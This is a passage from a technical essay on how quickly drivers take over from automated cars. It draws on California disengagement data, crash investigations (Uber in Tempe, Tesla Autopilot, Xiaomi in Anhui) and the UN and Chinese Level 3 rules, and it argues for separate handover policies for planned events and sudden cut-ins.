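For a few years, California recorded how quickly test drivers took over from automated cars in real traffic, which simulators cannot measure. Companies that test such cars on the state's roads must report every "disengagement", in which control passes from the automation to the test driver. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) notes that the reports for 2015 to 2017 also included the driver's reaction time. Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi analysed these times for tests from 2014 to 2017. According to Liang and colleagues, that analysis covered 1,143 takeovers at four manufacturers, with mean times from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The overall mean was 1.14 seconds, as mentioned earlier, which is less than half the average in the meta-analysis.

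The 1.14-second response time comes from people who were not reading when the request came. For a driver who responds that fast, a handover in a cut-in looks feasible. If the van pulls in 25 metres ahead, that driver needs 23 metres to respond and brake at 6 m/s².

### Why test drivers respond so quickly

*Autonomous Vehicles* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016) examined the first 15 months of the Californian reports, in which only two companies gave exact takeover times. Google's test drivers took over in 0.83 seconds on average across 165 system failures, and Mercedes-Benz's took over in 0.84 seconds on average across 487.

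Google reported formally training its drivers with a rain simulator and other staged hazards. Test drivers also had to watch the road constantly and were told to take control whenever they felt uneasy. At Mercedes-Benz, disengagements occurred almost once a mile, so a takeover can hardly have surprised anyone. Google's drivers took over just as quickly with only about one disengagement per 900 miles, which suggests that watching the road matters more than frequent practice.

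*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* compares these averages with ordinary brake reaction times, which are 1.13 seconds for car drivers and 0.60 seconds for motorcyclists. The Californian times are thus about what one would expect from people who are already attending to the road. They also leave out the time needed to notice the problem, because they were measured from the moment the car alerted the driver to a failure.

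Cut-ins are rare in these data. Of the 678 takeovers that Dixit and colleagues sorted by cause, 652 followed system failures, such as hardware or software faults, and only 11 followed another road user's actions. Nearly all the system failures happened on city streets, and only 13 happened on motorways.

The times are therefore a lower bound for a Level 3 driver, and even so, some takeovers were slow. The standard deviation at Mercedes-Benz was 0.90 seconds, larger than the mean. If the times follow a log-normal distribution, about one takeover in 20 took longer than 2.4 seconds, by which time the car would already have hit the van. Dixit and colleagues also found that reaction times lengthened as drivers covered more miles, which they attribute to growing trust. They cite an earlier experiment in which people braked about 0.27 seconds later in their own car than in a test car.

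A quick first input does not guarantee a good takeover either. In *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Favaro, Eurich and colleagues put 40 ordinary drivers in a simulator and told them to watch the road, as California required of test drivers. The automation switched off in a bend with no obstacle ahead, and warned the drivers only at that moment. The car left its lane in 69 per cent of cases, though all but one participant thought they had stayed in it. The car drifted sideways by an average of 0.9 metres at 55 mph and 2 metres at 65 mph. Most drivers began by steering and accelerating, and about a third of those drivers later remembered braking.

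### Takeovers that drivers start themselves

At Level 2, drivers often take over without any request, because they see something they dislike. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 such takeovers from 364 drivers, mostly in North America. The recordings come from openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system that either drove the car or logged what the factory system was doing. Each clip covers the ten seconds before and after the automation switched off.

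Wang and Zhou excluded takeovers in which the driver wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light, leaving 6,206. Where the driver braked or steered, the first input came before the automation switched off in 65.6 per cent of cases, typically by less than a tenth of a second. These drivers had usually seen the problem and decided what to do before they had control. They were also more likely to take over when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster than a typical human driver would, so they seem to have been comparing the car's driving with their own.

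Even so, the situation often got worse after the takeover. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5 per cent of them, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than in the previous five. Where the driver braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off.

Part of this decline is normal and does not mean that the driver braked too weakly. The time to collision starts to rise only when the car brakes, relative to the vehicle ahead, harder than

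(closing speed)² ÷ gap

This is twice the deceleration that would just avoid the collision. Behind the van at 25 metres, immediate braking at 2.5 m/s² is enough to prevent a crash, but the time to collision keeps falling unless the driver brakes harder than 4.9 m/s². The time to collision can therefore fall even when the driver brakes gently and avoids the crash. The finding still matters for system design, because the most dangerous moment tends to come after the driver has taken control, when the system may already have stopped helping because the handover counts as complete.

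Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers. Of these, 82 (11 per cent) involved a sudden cut-in and 323 involved rapid closing on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those 323, the vehicle ahead was visible on the video, but the recorded data on it were missing, late or wrong. If the automation was relying on the same faulty data, it could not have detected the need to request a takeover.

These 82 cut-ins show that drivers who are watching do take over in such situations on real roads. They do not give a success rate, because the collection contains only takeovers and omits every cut-in the automation handled alone.

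### The Uber crash in Tempe

Crash investigations cover single events in much finer detail. The most thorough concerns a test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras. The car, a Volvo XC90 with an experimental driving system from Uber, was travelling at about 70 km/h at night. Its operator was supposed to watch the road with her hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake.

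| Time before impact | Automation | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 s | Drives normally | Looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 s | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | Switches between "vehicle", "unknown object" and "bicycle" and predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 1.5 s | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Still looking down |
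| 1.2 s | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 s before impact |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | |
| 0.02 s | Switches off | Starts to steer |
| 0 s | Hits the pedestrian at 63 km/h | Brakes 0.7 s later |

Uber added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing. In an emergency, the software waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took control. It gave no alert when the pause began. If maximum braking could still prevent the collision after the pause, the car would brake. If not, it would sound the alert and slow gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to soften an impact. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving.

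This design left the operator to handle the emergencies that gave her the least time. The sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, which would have been enough time for many distracted drivers to respond. But each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It identified the collision risk 1.2 seconds before impact and alerted the operator with 0.2 seconds left.

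The automation could still have helped in those 1.2 seconds. Braking at 7 m/s², the system's own limit, after the 0.35-second delay assumed in the United Nations regulation would have reduced the speed at which the car hit the pedestrian from 63 km/h to roughly 45. Uber later changed the software to brake as hard as allowed to make a crash less severe, and left the Volvo's own system switched on.

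As in a cut-in, the time budget here started only when the software recognised that the paths would cross, although the sensors were already tracking the pedestrian. Sensors can likewise track a van in the next lane long before it becomes a hazard. Better software could have recognised the pedestrian's path several seconds earlier, whereas a van driver may not decide to change lanes until a second or two before doing so.

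The NTSB also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A Level 3 driver reading a book would have been no more able to respond than the operator in this crash was.

### Autopilot and hazards in plain view

The US road safety agency, NHTSA, spent several years investigating crashes in which drivers were using Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system. Fortune (2022) reported an early finding that, in crashes involving emergency vehicles, Autopilot gave up control on average less than a second before impact. In the crashes with video, an attentive driver should have been able to see the emergency vehicle for about eight seconds before impact. Automatic emergency braking slowed the car in about half the cases.

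The last-second switch-off can hardly count as a handover, since it left no driver enough time to do anything useful. It also wasn't the main reason for these crashes, because an attentive driver with eight seconds of clear view could have braked long before the automation switched off.

NHTSA's closing analysis, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, object or person in its path. For 109 of these, investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible to an attentive driver.

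| Hazard visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 s | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 s | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 s | 8 | 7% |

In more than half the crashes the driver had at least five seconds to react, so most of them resulted from inattention rather than a lack of time. Braking behaviour also suggests this. In 135 crashes where investigators could establish what the driver did, 82 per cent of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

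The other half of the table is more relevant to Level 3. In 50 of the 109 crashes, even an attentive driver would have had less than five seconds to see the hazard. If the car had detected the hazard at the same moment and requested a takeover from a driver who was reading, the request would usually have come too late.

The 7 per cent probably understates the share of sudden hazards. NHTSA set aside 165 of the 956 crashes because another vehicle was at fault, and a crash caused by a driver who cut in sharply would most likely have been among them.

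NHTSA also found 55 crashes in which the driver seems to have accidentally switched off the steering assistance, which a tug on the wheel could do, while the cruise control stayed on. In 43 of these cases, the crash happened within five seconds of the switch-off. The drivers apparently did not know they had taken over the steering. A takeover therefore also needs a clear signal that it has happened, even when the driver caused it.

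Crash files like these cannot be used to calculate a crash rate. Tesla mostly receives crash data only when an airbag, a belt tensioner or a similar device fires, and only 18 per cent of police-reported crashes in the United States involve an airbag. Some severe crashes go unrecorded because the car has no mobile signal or its antenna breaks. The files also leave out cases where the driver saw the hazard in time and there was no crash.

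### The Xiaomi crash in Anhui

On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in the Chinese province of Anhui, killing the three people inside. The car's Level 2 motorway assistance was on. Roadworks had diverted traffic onto the opposite carriageway. Zhu, in *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead*, lists the company's preliminary data, which give these times:

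- 22:36:48: the car tells the driver to hold the steering wheel.
- 22:44:24: it warns of an obstacle ahead and starts to slow down from 116 km/h.
- 22:44:25: the driver takes control, turns the wheel 22 degrees to the left and presses the brake pedal to 31 per cent.
- 22:44:26: the pedal is at 38 per cent.
- 22:44:26 to 22:44:28: the car hits the barrier at an estimated 97 km/h.

The driver took over about a second after the warning, roughly as fast as the Californian test drivers. That takeover time would look excellent in an experiment, but a fatal crash still followed.

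Whether harder braking would have saved the occupants depends on the exact time between the warning and the impact. The company gives times only in whole seconds, so the gap was somewhere between about 2 and 4 seconds. With 4 seconds, the car was nearly 120 metres from the barrier, and braking at 6 m/s² could have stopped it in just under 100. With 2 seconds, it was about 60 metres away and would still have hit the barrier at around 77 km/h under the same braking. *小米SU7事故后* (2025), a report in the newspaper 南方都市报 (Southern Metropolis Daily), puts the detection about 2 seconds before the collision, which supports the shorter estimate.

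In the same report, Xiaomi explains that the car's automatic emergency braking does not respond to traffic cones, water-filled barriers, stones or animals. If the obstacle was one of these, the system would have given the driver little help with braking. In September 2025, Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7s for a software update because the motorway assistance might not adequately recognise or respond to extreme situations, according to the OECD's *Xiaomi Recalls Over 116,000 SU7 EVs* (2025).

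This crash was not a cut-in either, and the difference matters for handover policy because maps can show roadworks in advance but not a van that is about to change lanes. Roadworks stay in place for hours or days, so with up-to-date map data the car could have asked the driver to take over a minute before the diversion. Because the car detected them late, a takeover that could have been calm became an emergency.

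### Level 3 cars on the road

Level 3 cars would provide more direct evidence, but there have been few of them and most have driven slowly. Honda launched the first in Japan in 2021, for traffic jams at up to 50 km/h. Mercedes-Benz followed in Germany in 2022 and BMW in 2024, both with a limit of 60 km/h. Mercedes-Benz raised its limit to 95 km/h in 2025.

In China, regulators gave two Level 3 models conditional approval in 2025, as 蔺 (2026) reports in *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测*. One, from Changan, may drive itself at up to 50 km/h, and the other, from Arcfox, at up to 80 km/h. The government published a mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 cars in August 2026, and it is due to take effect on 1 July 2027. In an interview with the state broadcaster's news service, 央视新闻 (*新闻1+1丨L3、L4级自动驾驶，离我们还有多远？*, 2026), Xiong Lu, who heads the automotive school at Tongji University, said that the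 standard requires the system to give the driver 10 seconds to take over. He also said he expects Level 3 cars to reach the market steadily once the standard takes effect.

A low speed limit makes sharp cut-ins less severe, because the vehicle cutting in is moving forwards and the closing speed cannot exceed the car's own speed. At 60 km/h, the worst case is a vehicle that has almost stopped. In that case, the average driver still needs more than twice the gap that the automation needs, so the speed limit does not make the handover any more workable. Because cut-ins are less severe at low speeds, a good safety record in traffic jams would be weak evidence about cut-ins at 120 km/h.

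Xiong also reports that the Chinese standard expects about one accident per 10,000 hours of driving. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system does no worse, its maker would need about 30,000 hours without an accident, which a thousand cars could cover in 30 hours each. It is therefore practical to check the rate for accidents of all kinds, provided that makers publish the hours driven along with the crashes. Fatal crashes are far rarer, so checking their rate would take far longer.

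Until such records exist, Level 2 crashes have to stand in for Level 3 crashes. Level 3 drivers would probably need longer to take over than Level 2 records suggest, because Level 2 drivers are supposed to watch the road. Sudden hazards would probably cause crashes less often at Level 3, because the system has to handle emergencies itself.

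## What the rules require: a handover for one class, automatic braking for the other

Level 3 cars are still rare, but detailed rules for them already exist. The most specific is UN Regulation 157, which 59 parties to the UN's agreement on vehicle standards applied in 2025, according to the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs (*UN R157*, 2025). It covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. A system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself to reach a safer place to stop. The regulation has one procedure for returning control to the driver, which begins with a takeover request, and another for an imminent collision, which involves no request.

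### Returning control to the driver

A takeover request starts the "transition phase", in which the car keeps driving. The car may slow down but must not stop unless the situation requires it, for example because an obstacle blocks the lane. The reason for the request determines how early it must come.

For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the system has to work backwards from the event. The request must come early enough that the car could still stop before the exit if the driver never responded. The car must wait at least 10 seconds for a response before it starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, and it should then brake at no more than 4 m/s². If it keeps its speed *v* while it waits, the time budget has to be at least

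10 s + *v*/(2 × 4 m/s²)

At 120 km/h this is 14.2 seconds, or 472 metres. A car that stops more gently has to request the takeover earlier.

For an unplanned event, the car must request a takeover as soon as it detects the problem, but the rules set no minimum time. The car might detect fog 20 seconds ahead, but a load that falls from a lorry 60 metres ahead of a car doing 120 km/h leaves less than 2 seconds. A general clause requires every request to leave enough time for a safe transition, which no system can guarantee if the problem appears that late.

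In such cases, the car protects its occupants by carrying out its other duties, which continue after the request. It must be able to stop by itself behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed at which it operates. In Tanshi and Söffker's scenario, where a stationary vehicle blocks the lane 250 metres ahead of a car doing 130 km/h, braking at 3 m/s² would stop the car about 20 metres short. Many experimenters use such an obstacle to test the driver, but Regulation 157 requires the car to avoid it.

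The driver can also trigger a request by leaving the seat for more than a second or unbuckling the seat belt. The car must check that the driver is available. At least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, must each have confirmed this within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise, the car gives a warning and requests a takeover within 15 seconds. Under these limits, a driver could be asleep for up to 45 seconds before the request and 55 seconds before the car begins to stop.

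The takeover request must combine a light with a sound or a vibration. If the driver was watching a film on a built-in screen, the screen must switch off at once. Within 4 seconds, the car must make the warning more insistent and add a vibration or jolt if the warning had none. If the driver still does not respond, the minimum risk manoeuvre may start no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. In this manoeuvre, the car turns on its hazard lights and stops in its own lane or in a safer place that it can reach. The driver can take over at any point until the car has stopped.

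After a severe failure, such as the loss of the power supply, the car may start the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately instead of waiting 10 seconds, though it must still try to make a safe handover possible.

### When a collision is imminent

The regulation defines an imminent collision risk as a situation in which the car cannot avoid a collision by braking at less than 5 m/s². The car must then carry out an emergency manoeuvre by braking as hard as necessary, swerving, or both. It may cross a lane marking only if its sensors give it enough information about the traffic ahead, beside and behind, and swerving is at least as safe as braking.

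| | Takeover request | Minimum risk manoeuvre | Emergency manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Planned or unplanned event, failure, unavailable driver | No response for at least 10 s, or a severe failure | Collision that braking below 5 m/s² cannot prevent |
| Braking | The car may slow down | Normally up to 4 m/s² | Up to full braking |
| Required signal | Light plus sound or vibration | Light plus sound or vibration | Light |
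| Automation afterwards | Off once the driver has taken over | Off until the next engine start | Continues to drive |

As the last row shows, a driver who fails to respond to a takeover request loses the use of the automation until the next engine start. After an emergency manoeuvre, however, the automation continues driving, and if the car has stopped, it may set off again by itself. Handling an emergency caused by another road user is part of the driving that the system has taken over, so the driver does not need to do anything.

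When the van cuts in while driving 40 km/h slower, the car must avoid a crash only if the gap is at least about 14 metres, as calculated earlier. At shorter gaps, it must still reduce the harm, and the regulation forbids the system from switching itself off or unreasonably changing its control strategy. A Level 3 system that gave up control less than a second before impact, as Autopilot did on average in the emergency-vehicle crashes that NHTSA examined, would break this rule.

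The driver can still intervene, but the regulation lets the system delay deactivation until the danger has passed, so a startled driver who grabs the wheel does not necessarily cancel the braking. This delay is optional, so one carmaker may let the driver switch the system off during an emergency manoeuvre while another does not. The system may also weaken or ignore a driver's input that would itself cause an imminent collision.

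A cut-in can still lead to a takeover request indirectly. If the driver presses the brake firmly during the emergency, the car must issue a request, because it has to treat deliberate use of the pedals as a sign that the driver wants control. It must also issue one after a collision if traffic law requires the car to stop or respond in some other way.

### Cut-ins that trigger neither procedure

Many cut-ins are too sharp for a handover but do not count as emergencies. Braking at just under 5 m/s², after the 0.35-second delay in the regulation's formula, is enough to avoid the van at any gap above about 16 metres. On a dry road, the van's cut-in therefore has three possible outcomes:

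| Gap when the van enters the lane | Braking needed | Car's duty | Required signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 16 m | Under 5 m/s² | Avoid the collision by ordinary braking | None |
| 14 to 16 m | 5 to 6 m/s² | Avoid the collision by an emergency manoeuvre | Light |
| Less than 14 m | Over 6 m/s² | Carry out an emergency manoeuvre and reduce the harm | Light |

The duties to avoid the collision assume that the van's sideways movement was visible for long enough and that the van keeps its speed.

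The cut-in at 25 metres falls well inside the top row. The car brakes, lets the gap grow again and drives on, without requesting a takeover or having to signal the driver. The average driver needs a gap of 41 metres, so between 16 and 41 metres the automation has to handle, with ordinary braking alone, a hazard that this driver could not. The car also has general duties to anticipate what other road users, including vehicles that cut in, are about to do, and to restore a safe distance after a cut-in without braking harshly.

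Leaving the driver out of these cases is sensible, but it creates a small gap in protection. The system may delay its deactivation only during an emergency manoeuvre. If the van cuts in at 25 metres and the alarmed driver takes the wheel and brakes harder than the car, the system switches off. The driver could then lift off the brake too soon and crash, as described earlier. The regulation requires the separate automatic emergency braking to stay active after the system switches off, which should reduce the harm from most such mistakes.

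Like any fixed limit, 5 m/s² separates cases that are nearly the same. A cut-in that needs braking at 4.9 m/s² is almost as urgent as one that needs 5.1 m/s². On a wet road, a collision counts as imminent even at a larger gap if the car could avoid it only by braking harder than the tyres allow.

### What changed in June 2026

In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that sets vehicle standards, amended about 90 existing regulations, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes the amendment proposed for Regulation 157 as a single new paragraph exempting any lane-keeping system already approved under the new UN regulation on automated driving systems. The proposed amendment did not change the handover or emergency rules. A 2025 amendment dealt with lane changes and the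 system's status after an engine start. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) also lists a British proposal from May 2026 that would tidy up the introduction, reword the general safety duty and tighten the reporting of critical incidents.

The exemption may matter because a carmaker could seek approval for a motorway system under the new regulation once it applies, and would then not have to meet Regulation 157's figures of 4 seconds, 10 seconds and 5 m/s².

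### The new UN rules for automated driving

The World Forum adopted the new rules on 24 June 2026 in two versions with a shared technical basis. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise one another's approvals, including Japan and the countries of the European Union. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and it is not binding in itself. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each signatory is expected to start the process of taking all or part of it into national law, and must explain in writing if it decides it cannot.

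Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month of the vote, but the United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July gives the contracting parties six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

Both versions distinguish systems that need a "fallback user", a person who must take over on request, from systems that do not. A Level 3 car needs one. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle-security company, such a system must check that the fallback user is ready before it transfers control. If nobody is available or the person does not respond, the car must bring itself to a safe, controlled state, called a mitigated risk condition.

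The new rules call the handover a "deactivation procedure", and the system may complete it only if the user is "suitably engaged". At present this involves touching the steering wheel and looking at the area relevant to driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) shows that experts were still adjusting the wording on gaze in May 2026, a month before the vote. In the same edits, they added a deceleration of 4 m/s² for stops without the user's help to a table in an annex, matching the figure in Regulation 157.

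The procedure itself appears to have no fixed length. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety organisation, submitted proposed changes that refer to "the time available for transition" where Regulation 157 gives 10 seconds (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). They also point out that the existing text does not clearly define when a system-initiated handover begins, and they want to clarify that an early notice telling the user to get ready does not start the procedure.

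Their most relevant proposal is that a car with too little time for a handover would have to bring itself to a mitigated risk condition and would not be allowed to start a deactivation procedure. This would settle cases like the Anhui crash, if the car there had been Level 3, because a system that detected the roadworks seconds ahead would have to stop by itself. The proposal fits a sudden cut-in less well. A car that has braked for the van has no reason to end its journey, so it should make an emergency manoeuvre and then drive on under automation, as in Regulation 157.

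Other proposals would require warnings to become more insistent if the user does not re-engage, and would have the car give up control gradually and take it back if the user is not driving safely. None of these proposals is likely to become binding soon. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a list on the website NewlyPossible.org, describes a joint plan from November 2026 by seven parties, including China, the European Union and the United States, to revise both sets of rules. The plan sets a target of January 2028 or sooner for the first drafts and January 2029 for the last.

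### China's mandatory standard

China published GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, on 30 July 2026. It replaces a recommended standard from 2024 and covers passenger and freight vehicles, according to the technology news site TechNode. China's delegate to the UN working party on automated vehicles said the national rules are based on the draft Global Technical Regulation and have more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

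One of these details is the 10-second rule, which Xiong Lu describes in CCTV News' *L3、L4级自动驾驶，离我们还有多远？* (2026) as time for the driver to take over in dangerous situations that the system cannot handle. Taken literally, the rule means that a carmaker cannot rely on the driver for any hazard less than 10 seconds away, so the automation has to deal with a sharp cut-in. Xiong also says that every Level 3 car must have a driver monitoring system and that the automation must drive at least as well as a competent, attentive person.

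差评's *开车可以不系安全带了？* (2026), a popular commentary on the version submitted for final approval in June, describes the procedure in more detail. The system must warn the driver at least 10 seconds ahead by sound, light and touch. If the driver has not responded after 10 seconds, or a severe failure leaves no time for a warning, the car carries out a minimum risk manoeuvre. It should try to stop at the roadside or, failing that, in its own lane. The system must also detect a distracted driver, although it is not obvious what counts as distraction when the driver is allowed to look away. Regulation 157 avoids this difficulty by checking whether the driver is available, not whether they are watching the road.

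The two 10-second rules may differ slightly. Under Regulation 157, the car waits 10 seconds for the driver and must then still have room to stop before a planned event, so at 120 km/h it has to request the takeover at least 14.2 seconds ahead. If the Chinese standard allowed a request exactly 10 seconds ahead and also made the car wait 10 seconds, the car would reach the limit of its automation at full speed. To avoid this, a carmaker would have to request the takeover earlier or start slowing the car during the wait.

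Even so, the number probably comes from Regulation 157, because the three figures 差评 lists for lane changes also appear there. The car must not force a vehicle behind it to brake harder than 3 m/s², must leave that vehicle a gap of at least 1 second, and must allow for traffic going 30 km/h over the speed limit.

Chinese drivers often complain that assistance systems quit 0.1 seconds before a crash, and 差评 presents the 10-second rule as the answer. Under that rule, a system cannot lawfully hand over at the last moment, but neither Xiong nor 差评 mentions an explicit ban like the one in Regulation 157. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, the Supreme People's Court also confirmed in September 2026 that judges may order carmakers to provide complete driving data when the cause of a crash is disputed, so the data should show a last-moment switch-off.

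### Is ten seconds enough?

Ten seconds is enough for most drivers to take over, but a few in the experiments described earlier took longer, up to 21 seconds among those who were reading in Eriksson and Stanton's study.

Under Regulation 157, a driver's slow response does not cause a collision. At 120 km/h, braking at 4 m/s² takes another 8.3 seconds, so the driver has about 18 seconds in all before the car stands still. The danger is that the car stops on a motorway, possibly in a live lane with traffic approaching from behind. The regulation therefore requires systems that drive faster than 60 km/h to be able to change lanes during the stop.

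The 10-second figure is a reasonable choice from the middle of the 5 to 15 seconds that researchers recommend. No experiment produced that exact number, and 9 or 12 would have been about as easy to defend. A longer wait would help slow drivers, but it would also keep a faulty car on the road longer. The regulation sets only a minimum, so a carmaker may let the car wait longer if that is safe.

A more serious objection is that the 10 seconds protect slow drivers but not hasty ones. After a request, a system under Regulation 157 may switch off as soon as the driver holds the wheel and looks at the road or the mirrors. The average driver on the Gothenburg track had done both after about 3 seconds. Someone who has just looked up may not know what is in the next lane, and the regulation does not require the car to check whether they do. It allows the steering assistance to fade out gradually,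 which helps the driver hold the lane but not judge the traffic. The October proposals address this problem more directly by requiring the user to have shown an appropriate response before the car gives up control.

### Does a number belong in the law?

The new UN rules rely mainly on a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. The carmaker submits it and the authorities examine it. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary, contrasts this with a single fixed measure of performance. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's delegate to the World Forum said the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring of cars in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

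This approach makes sense because the time a driver needs varies so much that any single number is too long for some handovers and too short for others. A legal minimum can also become a target, so a carmaker that could easily announce a motorway exit a minute ahead might give only the 14 seconds the law requires.

On the other hand, an authority can check a number and compare it between cars, and a carmaker cannot argue it down. This matters more when countries recognise one another's approvals, because a lenient decision in one country counts in all of them. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) notes that Regulation 185 provides for this recognition. British officials have already found requirements in the regulation that have no matching provision for assessing them.

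Regulation 185 could allow a weaker standard for cut-ins than Regulation 157. It measures a system against a competent and careful human driver. If an authority took this to mean the attentive driver modelled in Regulation 157, who needs a gap of 23 metres to avoid the van, a car that crashed at a gap of 20 metres might pass. Regulation 157 requires the car to avoid that crash, because its formula sets the limit at 14 metres. The new rules also require that a system pose no unreasonable risk. An authority could use that clause to insist on the stricter standard, but it would have to justify this each time.

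Numerical limits are easier to justify for automatic braking than for driver takeovers. At a given speed, the distance a car needs to brake depends on its tyres and sensor delay, which vary little between cars of the same type, while takeover times vary widely between drivers. A rule that sets a minimum wait for the driver and requires the car to stop safely is therefore easier to defend than a claim that a particular number of seconds is enough.

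## How a system's handover policy should differ between the two classes

One comparison can settle whether a Level 3 car should ask its driver to take over or deal with a situation by itself:

time available ≥ predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The time budget is how long the driver would have if the car requested a takeover now. If it is long enough, the car makes the request. If not, the automation brakes or swerves first and hands over afterwards only if there is still a reason to.

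The system should base its predicted takeover time on a slow driver. By the earlier rough estimate from Körber's results, 1 in 20 drivers who are on the phone in dense traffic needs about 6 seconds or more. A buffer of about 5 seconds seems reasonable, for reasons given below, so the car needs about 11 seconds before it can rely on such a driver. Some drivers never respond, so the car must also make the request while it can still stop by itself.

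Liang's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, makes a similar distinction, covering planned events and leaving sudden ones, such as an obstacle entering the lane, to the automation. *When Context Dominates* (2026) found that the type of hazard was the main influence on how drivers took over, and recommends that cars classify hazards and issue earlier or more urgent requests for moving pedestrians. Classifying the hazard is sensible, but the car should first use the classification to decide whether it or the driver should act, because a more urgent request is the wrong response to a pedestrian who steps out 2 seconds ahead.

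### Three situations at 120 km/h

At 120 km/h, a motorway exit two minutes ahead is 4 kilometres away, which leaves ample time for a takeover. The car can request the takeover 30 seconds before the exit. If nobody responds, it can wait almost 26 seconds before it has to brake at 4 m/s² to stop before the exit, which is just long enough for the slowest person in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment to take over.

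Suppose the car detects roadworks 9 seconds ahead, at a distance of 300 metres. Because 9 seconds is less than 11, the car should slow down gently from the moment it requests a takeover. If it kept its speed, it would have to start braking to a stop after 4.8 seconds, while some drivers were still putting down their books. Braking at 2 m/s² to 60 km/h stretches the 9 seconds to more than 13, so the car can wait about 11 seconds after the request before it has to brake to a stop. The driver also takes over at half the speed. Slowing down on a motorway carries some risk of being hit from behind, but 2 m/s² is mild braking.

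If a van cuts in 22 metres ahead, driving 40 km/h slower, the car would hit it in 2 seconds without braking. A driver who has been reading cannot take over and brake in that time, however good the prediction. The automation avoids the van by braking at 3.4 m/s², and the gap stops shrinking less than 4 seconds after the cut-in. The car then drives on without requesting a takeover, because it no longer has a reason to.

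The car needs a good prediction of whether the driver can take over safely only if it detects the limit of its automation between about 5 and 25 seconds ahead, because hardly any distracted driver could do so with less time and nearly everyone could with more.

### Adaptive time budgets

For cases within that range, several research groups propose adaptive time budgets, in which the car predicts how long this driver will take and adds a buffer. To find the right buffer, Liang, Calvert and van Lint, in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, tested 57 people in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. The automation drove at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway while participants memorised the recent positions of a box on a screen. Three beeps and a message then asked them to take over and pass a crash that blocked the lane 7 seconds ahead. Each person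 made nine takeovers, one for each combination of three traffic densities and three levels of memory task, and said after each how much more or less time they would have liked.

No driver crashed, and those who still had 5 to 6 seconds left after their first input felt safest and most satisfied and braked most gently. Denser traffic made every measure worse, while a harder memory task affected only some of them. Most drivers wanted a time budget of more than 7 seconds. From their answers, the researchers derived a rule that sets the budget by adding 6.35 seconds to the predicted takeover time if that time is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. Compared with the budgets drivers had asked for, the rule's average error was 13 per cent smaller than that of a fixed 7 seconds.

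The evidence for these buffers doesn't justify their decimal precision, because the experimenters never varied the buffer. Every request came 7 seconds ahead, so a driver with 6 seconds left was one who had responded within a second. Such drivers may have done better because they were more alert or more skilled. Five to six seconds is also close to the longest buffer that a 7-second budget allows, so this experiment can't show whether 8 seconds would be better. No participant experienced an adaptive budget. In the experiment mentioned earlier that did vary the buffer, drivers preferred 4 seconds.

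The rule also has an odd jump. A driver whom the car expects to take 2.9 seconds gets 9.25 seconds in all, but one whom it expects to take 3.1 seconds gets 8.4, so the slower driver gets the later request. (The thesis puts the jump at 2 seconds in its conclusion, while the paper has 3.) A straight line that the same researchers fitted to their data avoids the problem:

preferred time budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 s

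For a driver who takes 6 seconds, this gives 11.3 seconds, close to the 11 seconds used above.

### How a car can predict takeover time

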